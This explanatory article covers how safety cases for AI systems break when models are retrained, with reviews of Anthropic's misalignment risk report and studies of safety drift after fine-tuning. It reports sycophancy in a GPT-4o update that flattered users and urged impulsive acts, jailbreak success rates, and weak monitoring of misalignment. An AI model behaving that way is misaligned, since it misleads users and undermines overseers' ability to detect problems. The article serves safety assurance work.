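The two companies also meant different things by harm. Google DeepMind's claim concerned "severe harm" and gave no figure, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. Evidence that a model will not cause a billion-dollar loss says nothing about a loss of $50 million, which would be far over RobotCorp's limit. Reuse in the other direction would have been easier, since a sound case for a $10 million limit would also cover larger losses in the same setting. (The supplier's case also had unresolved objections, some of which its own authors had identified, so a better match of scope would not have been enough.)

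Barrett and colleagues propose that AI developers supply a case for the model as a component, together with *safety application conditions*. These are the assumptions about use under which the component's claim holds, and the duties that the claim places on whoever builds the component into a larger system. The idea is well established elsewhere:

- **Rail.** EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling, has suppliers list the conditions that a railway must observe when it uses their equipment.
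- **Road vehicles.** Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part without a particular vehicle in mind, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumed about the vehicle, and the carmaker has to check that its vehicle fits.
- **Industrial equipment.** Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a compliant component comes with a safety manual containing what the buyer needs to know to use it safely.

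If the factory manufacturer had bought its detector, the supplier's conditions might be "at least 200 lux on the floor", "camera between 1 and 1.5 metres above the ground" and "everyone on foot wears a vest of the tested type". A duty might be "confirm the installed version before returning a vehicle to service". The vest condition would be an assumption in the supplier's argument, but it should be a goal in the manufacturer's argument, supported by evidence such as inspection records from the factory gate. The manufacturer has to prove that the conditions are met because it is the company that can observe the floor.

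One item in the proposal, aimed directly at updates, would have developers tie their capability test results to an identified configuration and publish them in a form that customers can use. A customer could then see that the results for Gemini 2.5 do not automatically apply to Gemini 2.6.

The practice is less certain to transfer well to general-purpose models. A signalling relay has a few known uses, and its maker can foresee most of what a railway might do with it. A language model has millions of users with different purposes, so a list of conditions could easily be too restrictive to follow or too general to be useful. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable models will soon be unable to argue that a model is harmless without supervision. They know of no published case arguing that a model is safe in every setting because its aims are sound. The conditions for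 such a model would probably require the customer to build its own supervision. RobotCorp would not have welcomed such a list, but it would have learned from it at the start what it lacked.

### Who has to be able to judge it

The words "acceptably safe" in G1 do not specify who must find the risk acceptable. Engineers, assessors and regulators read the case, and so does the person who must weigh the risk against the benefit and decide whether to use the system. The workers on floor A, who bear most of the risk, may want to know why they must wear the vest. No single document suits all of these readers, and GSN has no field to record which of them the author had in mind.

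It is as easy to lose sight of the decision a claim is meant to inform as of its intended reader. RobotCorp's chief executive first wanted to know whether to deploy the agent. Much of the evidence did not exist yet, so Barrett and colleagues changed the question to whether the head of product development should fund more safety work. The top claim is still worded as a claim about deployment, but the argument beneath it shows only that someone could support that claim later, if the company builds the planned safeguards and they perform as hoped. A customer who saw only the top claim would wrongly think it had already been supported.

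Barrett and colleagues worry most about the person who decides. Companies are under pressure to release quickly, and AI can now produce safety documents that read well even if nobody at the company understands them. They therefore ask decision-makers to sign a Personal Understanding Statement, itself a small safety case, with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D" on the basis of the analysis provided. The person has to show an understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reason for considering that decision instead of its alternatives. For the safety argument, the proposed tests include these:

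| Ability | What the decision-maker does | How someone judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describes the argument, without help, to someone who does not know it | The listener can restate it afterwards |
| Reason | Reconstructs why the authors dropped part of the supplier's argument | An expert compares the answer with the case |
| Predict | Predicts which claims weaken or collapse if the model changes in the middle of the deployment | An expert records the prediction before revealing the answer |
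| Challenge | Looks for an error that an expert has planted in the case | The expert records whether the person found it, and how |
| Revise | Works out how the case would have to change to support the decision | The authors have not yet designed a test |

The prediction test is the most useful one for updates, because a manager who knows in advance which claims depend on version 1.0 has a reason to stop the night-shift release that reciting the argument would not provide. Barrett and colleagues also suspect that prediction will be particularly important, but they have not yet run any of the tests. The team member who played the decision-maker for the safety argument was confident about its general structure but less sure about its treatment of a mid-deployment update, which they had read but could not verify. Other members found similar gaps, even though they had helped to build the case.

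No manager can check everything, so the statement allows decision-makers to rely on someone else's understanding if they give a reason. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. In a large company the chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify trust through a chain that long. A decision-maker could also pass every test on a case that is wrong, since most of the tests measure knowledge of the document.

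### A real claim, dated 15 July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a dated claim about real models. Its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) uses eight numbered claims to support an overall rating. The company published the report on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

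A coverage date commits the author to less than a claim window does, because it fixes only when the author believed the claim and doesn't cover any later day. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the date falls before the release of Claude Opus 5, so a customer who used that model in the autumn could not assume that the rating applied to it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier attempt by Anthropic to look further ahead, which argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. This is closer to RobotCorp's form of claim and has the same weakness, which is that nobody can test a future model.

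Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the July claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. A three-month window for the claim would have closed five days earlier.

METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who learns only that METR agreed would miss how soon that agreement could lapse. Safeguards might work equally well on the next model, but a developer hopes to make that model more capable. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes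 the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. The agreement applies to a set of models, and the date is just a way to identify them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes this explicit by referring to the "July 15th models".

The October review also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the audience. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident about the monitoring. Their review had limits too, since it was fairly light and they saw only the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the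 review, but did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some information because it would help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. The company's remedy is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. This helps, but the public still has to take a good deal on trust. METR used the new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

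In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view, rather than having to rely on evaluators' judgement in this way. This would also let them tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and accepts that companies will need some redactions. The withheld monitoring examples strongly support the argument, because publishing them would have changed what a careful reader believed.

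METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't judge the hidden evidence, but they can see which parts of the conclusion they are taking on trust. A safety case that relies on secret evidence could include a similar table.

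## The fixed conditions that retraining breaks

A safety case can name the model's version, state how long its claim lasts and describe the setting, and still rely on conditions that its author never argued for. Six of them matter most when the system contains a learned model. These conditions are reasonable to assume for a signalling relay, or for control software that nobody changes between certifications. GSN doesn't require them, but authors usually assume them when they use it.

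### The assured configuration stays frozen

The factory's test report supports G2 only while the vehicle runs version 1.0. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, gives the general rule that evidence is valid only in the context in which it was obtained or to which it applies.

With a language model, keeping the same version may not be enough. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The test questions covered topics such as whether a model would accept being stopped and whether it would refuse harmful requests. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful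 share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose.

Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A model could pass its tests and then behave worse after someone changes the reasoning setting, with no change in its version number. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and in small models, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary update hides a problem this way. It is still a good reason to record the reasoning setting as part of the configuration and to test the model with and without reasoning.

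### The owner of the safety case controls when the model changes

Change procedures normally start when someone in the organisation proposes a change, but nobody does so when a supplier alters a hosted model without notice.

An early and famous measurement of this came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

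| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Sensitive questions it answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a popular jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |

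The update made GPT-4 much harder to talk into answering sensitive questions, which its makers presumably wanted. The new version also wrote better code, but it began putting formatting marks around the code, so a customer's program that ran the output directly would have failed far more often. On the medical questions, the average score barely changed, but 12.2% of the answers did, and some of those were negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one wrong.

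The prime-number result attracted the most attention and the best criticism. In the first version of the study, all 500 test numbers were prime, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a further test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither really checked for divisors. The model's behaviour had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

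Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures in the table. The March version scored 84%, while a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%. This may not contradict the critics, who had left out numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version may have been good only at these easy ones.

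The criticism is therefore valid, but it does little to help the owner of a safety case. G2 is a claim about what the detector does on the factory floor, and an ability that the detector no longer uses there will not stop the vehicle. The critics similarly say that software built on these models can break when the models' behaviour changes, even if the models have lost no abilities.

OpenAI did offer dated versions, which let customers delay the change, but only for a few months. The problem has persisted. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider can redirect to newer versions. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

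### A small change has small and local effects

Engineers rely on this assumption when they divide a large safety case into modules. Jaradat and colleagues work with a process from an avionics industry group that matches each module to a part of the system, so that a change to one part should affect only one module. Engineers start by listing the changes they expect, because they need to know roughly what will change to draw useful module boundaries. Even for conventional systems, Jaradat and colleagues warn that a seemingly minor change can have a major impact on the argument.

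A learned model has no internal boundaries of this kind. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned open chat models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-service messages about bookings, then tried to get them to comply with harmful requests. On average, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The damage was worst when the training messages contained personal data. A reviewer who read "trained on booking enquiries" in a change note would struggle to guess that those tests needed repeating.

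Even a small update can make a model less safe, and the size of an update is evidently a poor guide to its effect because the direction matters so much. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports a test in which researchers applied only a quarter of a finished fine-tune's change to the weights. The measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.0 percentage points, with no detectable fall in the model's score on its own task. The full fine-tune had raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points, while two random changes of the same size moved it by only 0.3 points, one up and one down.

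In another experiment, fine-tuning made a model better at summarising news but raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points. A developer who checked only the model's summarising would have released it. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and the paper also examines how far such classifiers can be trusted. More cautious training settings may not solve the problem. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports significant drift under a conservative setting in every model fine-tuned from Gemma-3-1B-IT, the model that had drifted most.

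Some of the drift reported in this literature could be noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A fall from 42.6% to single digits is probably too large to be noise. A rise of four points could more easily be noise, although it appeared across three training runs and its error range excluded zero. Most of the evidence comes from small language models. A factory detector might be steadier, but its manufacturer would have to show that.

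### Engineers specify the behaviour before they test it

Lee and colleagues write that in a conventional safety case, engineers first fix the requirements, and the evidence then shows that the system behaves as specified. GSN arguments and AMLAS follow the same order. In a GSN argument, a goal sets a standard and a test report sits beneath it.

Developers of a large language model train it to predict the next piece of text and find out afterwards what it can do. They often have no correct answer to test against, so they argue by comparison, for instance that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that many of those baselines never had formal certification. After an update, an argument that version 1.1 is no worse than version 1.0 has the same weakness. It can be no stronger than the safety case for version 1.0, and after several updates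 it may rest on a model that nobody uses any more.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study of ordinary fine-tuning, suggests that "no worse" is hard to define. The team examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled fine-tunes that the team could compare with the originals. The safety changes were large and often contradictory, with a model improving on some safety tests and getting worse on others. If the claim is only that the fine-tuned model "is still safe", its owner can pick a test that supports it. Khan and colleagues criticize the common practice of testing only the original model and assuming that its safety carries over.

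Averaging the test results does not solve this either. In Kaplan's experiments the harm was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and an overall score would not have shown it.

G2 is better defined, because it gives a number and specifies what to count. Retraining can still change behaviour that G2 does not cover. If version 1.1 starts braking for shadows under the dimmed lamps, it may easily pass the test for missed people and still cause a pallet to slide off the vehicle.

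### The list of hazards stays complete

An argument that addresses hazards one by one, like the one for the insulin pump, depends on a complete list of hazards, and an update to the model can introduce a hazard that isn't on the list.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its checks:

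- The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.
- The general behaviour tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the good results from users.

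Testing whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But nobody had written a release test for it, so in GSN terms the hazard was logged without a corresponding goal.

The update also combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A safety case based on separate assessments of each change would have supported approving all of them. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

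### The operating environment stays as described

In the factory argument, everything under G1 relies on the description of the floor in C2. Developers usually retrain a system to use it somewhere new, as with the night shift, so they often break this assumption on purpose. Users can also change the environment without telling anyone. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this use. The model's flattery mattered more for personal advice than it would have in a tool that people used mainly for spreadsheets.

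The most expensive example, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, involved no learning. On 4 June 1996 the rocket broke up less than 40 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times faster, and a number related to it grew too large for the software to convert. The backup unit shut down, and the main unit, which ran identical software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The flight computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

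The function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would use the same software, presumably because it seemed unwise to change something that worked.

The engineers' analysis had found seven variables at risk of a conversion error, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a large safety margin. One of these three, the velocity variable, did stay within its limit on Ariane 4. But the Board found no reference to this reasoning in the source code, and the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

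The Board recommended that specifications include the trajectory and that reviewers see every restriction on how equipment may be used. It also wanted engineers to give justification documents "the same attention as code" and to keep the two consistent. An assumption element reading "horizontal velocity stays below this limit for the first 40 seconds" would have given a reviewer of the new rocket something to check.

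### How new the problem is

Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems disrupt nearly all the premises of the classical safety case. Ariane 5 is a difficulty for the strongest form of that claim, because conventional engineers also relied on a sound argument after its setting had changed. Lee and colleagues accept that traditional cases already deal with probabilistic risk, human operators, incomplete observation and gradual drift in how people use a system. They think AI differs in where the uncertainty lies and when it appears, with much of it now arising after training or after release, when a classical argument would already be settled. They therefore propose safety cases that developers keep revising as the model evolves.

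The Ariane 5 investigators could read the program, find the unprotected conversion and reproduce the failure in simulation, and they published their report five weeks after starting work. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have played a part". The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was writing within days of the withdrawal, but its engineers also had no faulty line of code to look for. OpenAI had more chances to make a mistake, too, because it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, while the makers of Ariane 5 carried over their software for one new rocket.

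The old remedies, such as writing down assumptions and testing under the new conditions, still apply. They are harder to carry out when nobody can read the component to find out which assumptions it depends on, and when the next version is due in ten weeks.

### Whether anyone can draw the boundary

A more radical objection is that very capable systems may have no stable description to keep up to date. Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at York, argues this in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually around the parts that the designer controls. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks for which the designer is responsible, while one that is too wide makes the designer responsible for things that nobody on the project can influence. The engineers then state the operational design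 domain and normally consider only intended use.

Long argues that anyone who tries these steps on a highly capable AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study the same problems under the name of agent foundations, the theory of what it is for something to have goals and act on them. The system's boundary is hard to draw. If an AI agent writes a program, starts it on another machine and relies on its results, the program could count as part of the system or its environment. The operating domain is no easier to define. A carmaker can list roads and weather, but the domain of a general-purpose assistant includes almost anything a user might ask of it.

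Safety engineers can reply that they only have to assure one deployment of the model, not the model in general. Barrett and colleagues took this approach when they limited RobotCorp's coding agent to one team and a fixed set of permissions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers some support from a harder case, an AI coding agent working inside a leading AI lab. The researchers applied three established systems-safety methods to the agent, taking each as far as public information allowed. They found hazardous scenarios that current safety frameworks do not address, and could specify what the lab would have to disclose for the analysis to continue.

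The researchers got that far without a theory of agency, which counts against the view that the science has to come first. But they had to adapt the methods, found their limits in places, and did not try to assess the risk definitively. Finding hazards is also easier than showing that none remain. Long's objection therefore still partly holds, particularly after an update. A boundary drawn around permissions may be adequate for one model but not for its successor, because a more capable model can do more with the same permissions.

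## Tracing which parts of the argument an update invalidates

Long's objection applies mainly to systems without a clear boundary. The factory vehicle has one, but its manufacturer still has to work out which parts of the safety case hold after the night-shift release, a task engineers call change impact analysis. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), a case study at a maker of industrial control systems, cites a rule in IEC 61508 that requires an impact analysis when a modification affects an earlier phase of the work. The analysis must determine which software modules the modification affects and which safety activities the engineers have to repeat, but the rule does not specify a method for doing so.

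### Damage and recovery

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which Kelly and McDermid first presented in 1999, describes a method for tracing which parts of a GSN argument a change invalidates. Later methods build on it. Rolls-Royce supported the work, and its safety engineers helped identify the problems: changes that looked harmless could matter a great deal, indirect effects were hard to follow through pages of prose, and many safety cases never recorded the assumptions behind their claims.

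The procedure has five steps. The first three assess the damage and the last two repair it.

1. Someone notices that a requirement, a piece of evidence or part of the context no longer matches the world. This can be difficult. A railway's safety case might rely on drivers responding to a warning buzzer. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption fails although nobody has changed any equipment.
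2. The engineer finds the boxes in the diagram that correspond to the change and puts a cross on them.
3. The engineer follows the arrows from each crossed box. A doubtful solution casts doubt on the goals that rely on it. A doubtful goal casts doubt on its links to the boxes above and below it and to its context. A doubtful context affects its own goal and, by inheritance, everything beneath.
4. The engineer chooses a repair. It may be enough to weaken the requirement or narrow the context, or the claim may need new evidence.
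5. The engineer repairs the argument from the top down, starting with the highest damaged claim and ending at the evidence.

A repair can damage another part of the argument, so the engineer has to put it through the same steps.

Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that it responds in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code supports this with a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds. Then someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineer crosses out the analysis results, which puts the 2.7-second claim in doubt, and therefore the 5-second claim that relies on it. But the tests still support the 5-second claim with a good margin. The engineer could accept a weaker argument for a while, though the best repair is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool.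 If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would edit the 2.7-second claim and keep the 5-second claim unchanged.

The third step finds only the potential effects of a change and is deliberately pessimistic, so an engineer has to examine each flagged box and decide whether the change actually affects it. Kelly and McDermid built a software tool that follows the arrows, but they did not think a tool could make this decision. They recommend writing down the reason whenever an engineer decides that a flagged box is unaffected. In the factory, an engineer could write "the detector has no influence on stopping distance" beside G3, so that the next reviewer can challenge that reason.

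The reactor's argument withstood the damage because it had a margin and a second kind of evidence. Kelly and McDermid advise safety case authors to plan for both, comparing a margin to a car's crumple zone. I doubt either protects a claim about a learned model nearly as well. Suppose the manufacturer had tested version 1.0 on 30,000 scenes without a miss. That would be fairly strong evidence of a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, ten times better than G2 requires. But the tests established that margin only for version 1.0, and nothing limits how much worse version 1.1 might be. A year of accident-free operation would be a second kind of evidence, but it would also come from version 1.0, so a single retraining would put both in doubt.

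The arrows also show only some of the dependencies. A fault tree may take its failure rates from a separate study of component faults, but GSN has no arrow from one piece of evidence to another. Engineers have to find such dependencies before they start tracing, or they will miss parts of the argument that the update invalidates.

### How much change each part can absorb

Tracing along the arrows treats a small change to a component in the same way as a large one. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, instead calculate how much worse each part can get before the system misses its safety target. They start from a fault tree that gives a probability for every basic fault. For each fault in turn, they raise the probability, leaving the others alone, until the failure at the top of the tree exceeds its permitted probability.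 The sensitivity figure is

(highest tolerable probability − current probability) ÷ current probability,

so a low figure marks a part that tolerates little change.

Their example is the braking system of a hypothetical aircraft. The probability of losing the braking commands must stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and the current estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. A monitor that wrongly reports a failure can cause the loss by itself. Its probability is 8 × 10⁻⁷, which could rise about 40-fold before the system missed its target. A switch stuck in one position does harm only if a computer channel fails as well, so its probability could rise from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.145, a factor of roughly 11,000. (The paper prints a sensitivity of 51,182 for the switch, which does not follow from its own probabilities, but the ranking is the same either way.)

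Engineers then pick the faults most likely to change and write a *safety contract* for each. The contract guarantees that the system meets its target as long as the fault's probability stays below a stated ceiling, and a label links it to the matching goal in the GSN argument. If the probability is still below the ceiling after a change, the engineers only need to update the number.

In the factory, suppose a vehicle may hit a person in at most 1 in 1,000 hazardous scenes, and that the detector causes a collision in 0.5 scenes per 1,000 and the brakes in 0.01. Either rate could then rise by 0.49 per 1,000 within the limit if the other stayed the same. That rise would make the brakes' rate 50 times as high but would not quite double the detector's. The detector, which the manufacturer keeps retraining, therefore has the smaller proportional margin. It would also be hard to tell whether a new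 version had stayed within the limit, because 3,000 scenes without a miss can't distinguish a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 from one of 0.9.

The contract assumes that only one fault becomes more likely, that this fault remains independent of all the others, and that the logic of the fault tree stays the same. Retraining can violate each of these assumptions. A new detector might miss more people and respond more slowly, or it might start to fail in the same dim corner as a backup sensor. Jaradat and colleagues left the last three of their seven steps, which deal with an actual change, to future work. They showed how to prepare a safety case for changes but did not show how much effort this saves when a change occurs.

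### Flagging too much in order to miss nothing

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, turned the tracing into an algorithm. Engineers supply models of the old and new systems, a list of everything they added, deleted or modified, and trace links from parts of the system to boxes in the safety case. The algorithm works out which other parts of the system the change might affect, follows the trace links into the argument, and then follows the argument's own arrows. It gives every box one of three marks:

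- *Revise* means that the box refers to something that has changed, so its wording may be wrong.
- *Recheck* means that the wording can stay but the claim may no longer be true, or the evidence may no longer apply.
- *Reuse* means that the change does not affect the box.

The algorithm was tried on a car's power sliding door, which must not open above 15 km/h. When a backup switch was removed from the design, the algorithm marked eight boxes in the argument for revision and four for rechecking.

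Kokaly and colleagues call the algorithm sound, meaning that it does not miss any box the change affects. The price is that it also marks boxes that are fine. They describe six ways to reduce these false alarms, each of which requires the engineers to know something more:

| Technique | Example from the sliding door | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Link single terms instead of whole boxes | Removing the switch affects only the words "Redundant Switch" in a claim | Claims in which software can pick out the terms |
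| Ignore kinds of change that cannot matter | A new "stuck" state does not affect a claim about an open door | An expert's table of which links are sensitive to which changes |
| Use the logic of the strategy | If any one sub-goal is enough, doubt about one leaves the conclusion standing | Strategies with a precise logical meaning |
| Separate rewording from rechecking | Renaming the switch changes the text but not its truth | An expert's judgement that the change is only verbal |
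| Let stronger evidence through | Tests now show 100% accuracy for a claim that needs 90% | A table of which changes strengthen which evidence |
| Separate a claim from its integrity level (how rigorously ISO 26262 requires engineers to support it) | Dropping a test method lowers the level but does not change the claim | The standard's rules for levels and test methods |

Kokaly and colleagues counted a revision as 2 units of work and a recheck as 1. By that measure, the first technique alone reduced the work in the door example from 48 units to 28. They did not calculate the reductions from the other five techniques, and the units come from a formula rather than from measurements of engineers' time.

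For a retrained model, the fifth technique could easily be misused. If version 1.1 scores higher than version 1.0 on the same test, the manufacturer may conclude that the evidence is now stronger and skip the recheck. But a better average can hide negative flips, and the people the new version misses may be in the most dangerous places. The second technique is hard to apply because it relies on an expert reading the program to see, for example, that adding a state to a door does not affect a claim about open doors. Nobody can work out which claims are unaffected by reading a million changed weights.

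The guarantee that the algorithm misses nothing also depends on complete trace links and correct tables, and it covers only boxes that already exist. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm cannot tell when a new component needs a new argument. Similarly, if the retrained detector starts braking for shadows, the factory diagram has no box for the algorithm to mark.

### Tracing the night-shift release

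Suppose that the manufacturer runs this algorithm on the factory diagram, without the refinements, and that the only trace link from the detector leads to C1, the box that names version 1.0. The result depends on where C1 stands:

| Box | C1 attached to G1 | C1 attached to G2 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, detector version | Revise | Revise |
| G1, the brake is acceptably safe | Recheck | Recheck |
| G2, miss rate | Recheck | Recheck |
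| Sn1, 3,000 test scenes | Recheck | Recheck |
| G3, stopping distance | Recheck | Reuse |
| Sn2, track tests | Recheck | Reuse |
| C2, layout and lighting | Reuse | Reuse |
| A1, vests | Reuse | Reuse |

With C1 in its original place, G3 inherits it, so a change to the camera software means the manufacturer has to consider repeating the track tests. Moving C1 down to G2 still lets the doubt travel up to G1 but keeps it out of the other branch, unless someone applies Kelly and McDermid's rules mechanically. Under those rules a doubtful goal affects the boxes both above and below it, so the doubt would spread from G2 up to G1 and down again to G3, and Kelly and McDermid rely on the engineer to stop it.

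Moving C1 may not be an improvement, even though retraining a detector doesn't change the tyres, because the new detector may take longer to send the brake signal. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and needs up to 1.5 metres to brake. Version 1.0 takes 0.1 seconds to recognise a person and send the signal, while version 1.1, a larger model, takes 0.35 seconds. The vehicle therefore travels 0.7 metres before it starts braking instead of 0.2, which raises its maximum stopping distance from 1.7 metres to 2.2. With version 1.0 it would stop before reaching someone standing 2 metres ahead, but with version 1.1 it might hit them.

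Every goal below G1 is still true. The new model detects the person, as G2 requires, and the vehicle stops within 1.5 metres of the signal, as G3 requires. The original argument never included a claim about how soon the signal comes. The omission did no harm before the update because version 1.0 was fast enough.

The track tests may also depend on the detector more than the diagram suggests. Their results still apply if the testers sent the brake signal by pressing a button. But if they pushed a dummy in front of the camera and measured how far the vehicle travelled, the results include version 1.0's delay. With C1 on G1, the recheck mark on Sn2 would at least have prompted someone to check this. When C1 is on G2 instead, only the mark on G1 remains, and it doesn't indicate what to check.

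A better repair is to add a goal, "the detector sends the signal within 0.2 seconds of a person entering the vehicle's path", and to attach C1 to both that goal and G2. The trace then flags the new goal after every retraining and need not flag anything about the tyres. Where an author states the version therefore determines how much work an update causes. An author who wants less work has to find every other claim that depends on the detector, because the trace will not flag any that the author misses.

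Alternatively, the evidence itself can carry version information. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon propose giving every solution an *input manifest*, a list of the items used to produce the evidence, with their version numbers. A search for "detector 1.0" would then find Sn1 regardless of where C1 appears in the argument, and would also find Sn2 if the testers had listed the detector they used. If the manifests also recorded the inputs of each input, the search could follow the links between pieces of evidence that GSN leaves out. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tried the system, and a forgotten entry would do the same harm as a missing arrow.

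If the factory dims its lamps for the night shift, the manufacturer also has to revise C2. Because C2 is attached to G1, inheritance flags both branches again, and moving C1 saves no work in this case. A1 is not flagged in either column, although version 1.1 might detect vests less reliably than version 1.0 did.

### Keeping the damage local

If tracing flags too much of the argument, a safety-case author can try to structure it so that retraining affects only a small part. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety-case structure called ISCaP for a driverless car's perception component, which detects what is around the car. Its top claim puts an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. Each dangerous pattern of errors, such as losing sight of a stopped car ahead, has its own branch below that claim. Each branch multiplies three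 figures: how often the relevant driving situation arises, how often the pattern of errors occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. The second figure comes from the rate at which the component gets single frames wrong.

Salay and colleagues say that only these single-frame error rates need recalculating or rechecking when the component changes. The claims stay the same, and the higher-level figures follow from these rates by arithmetic.

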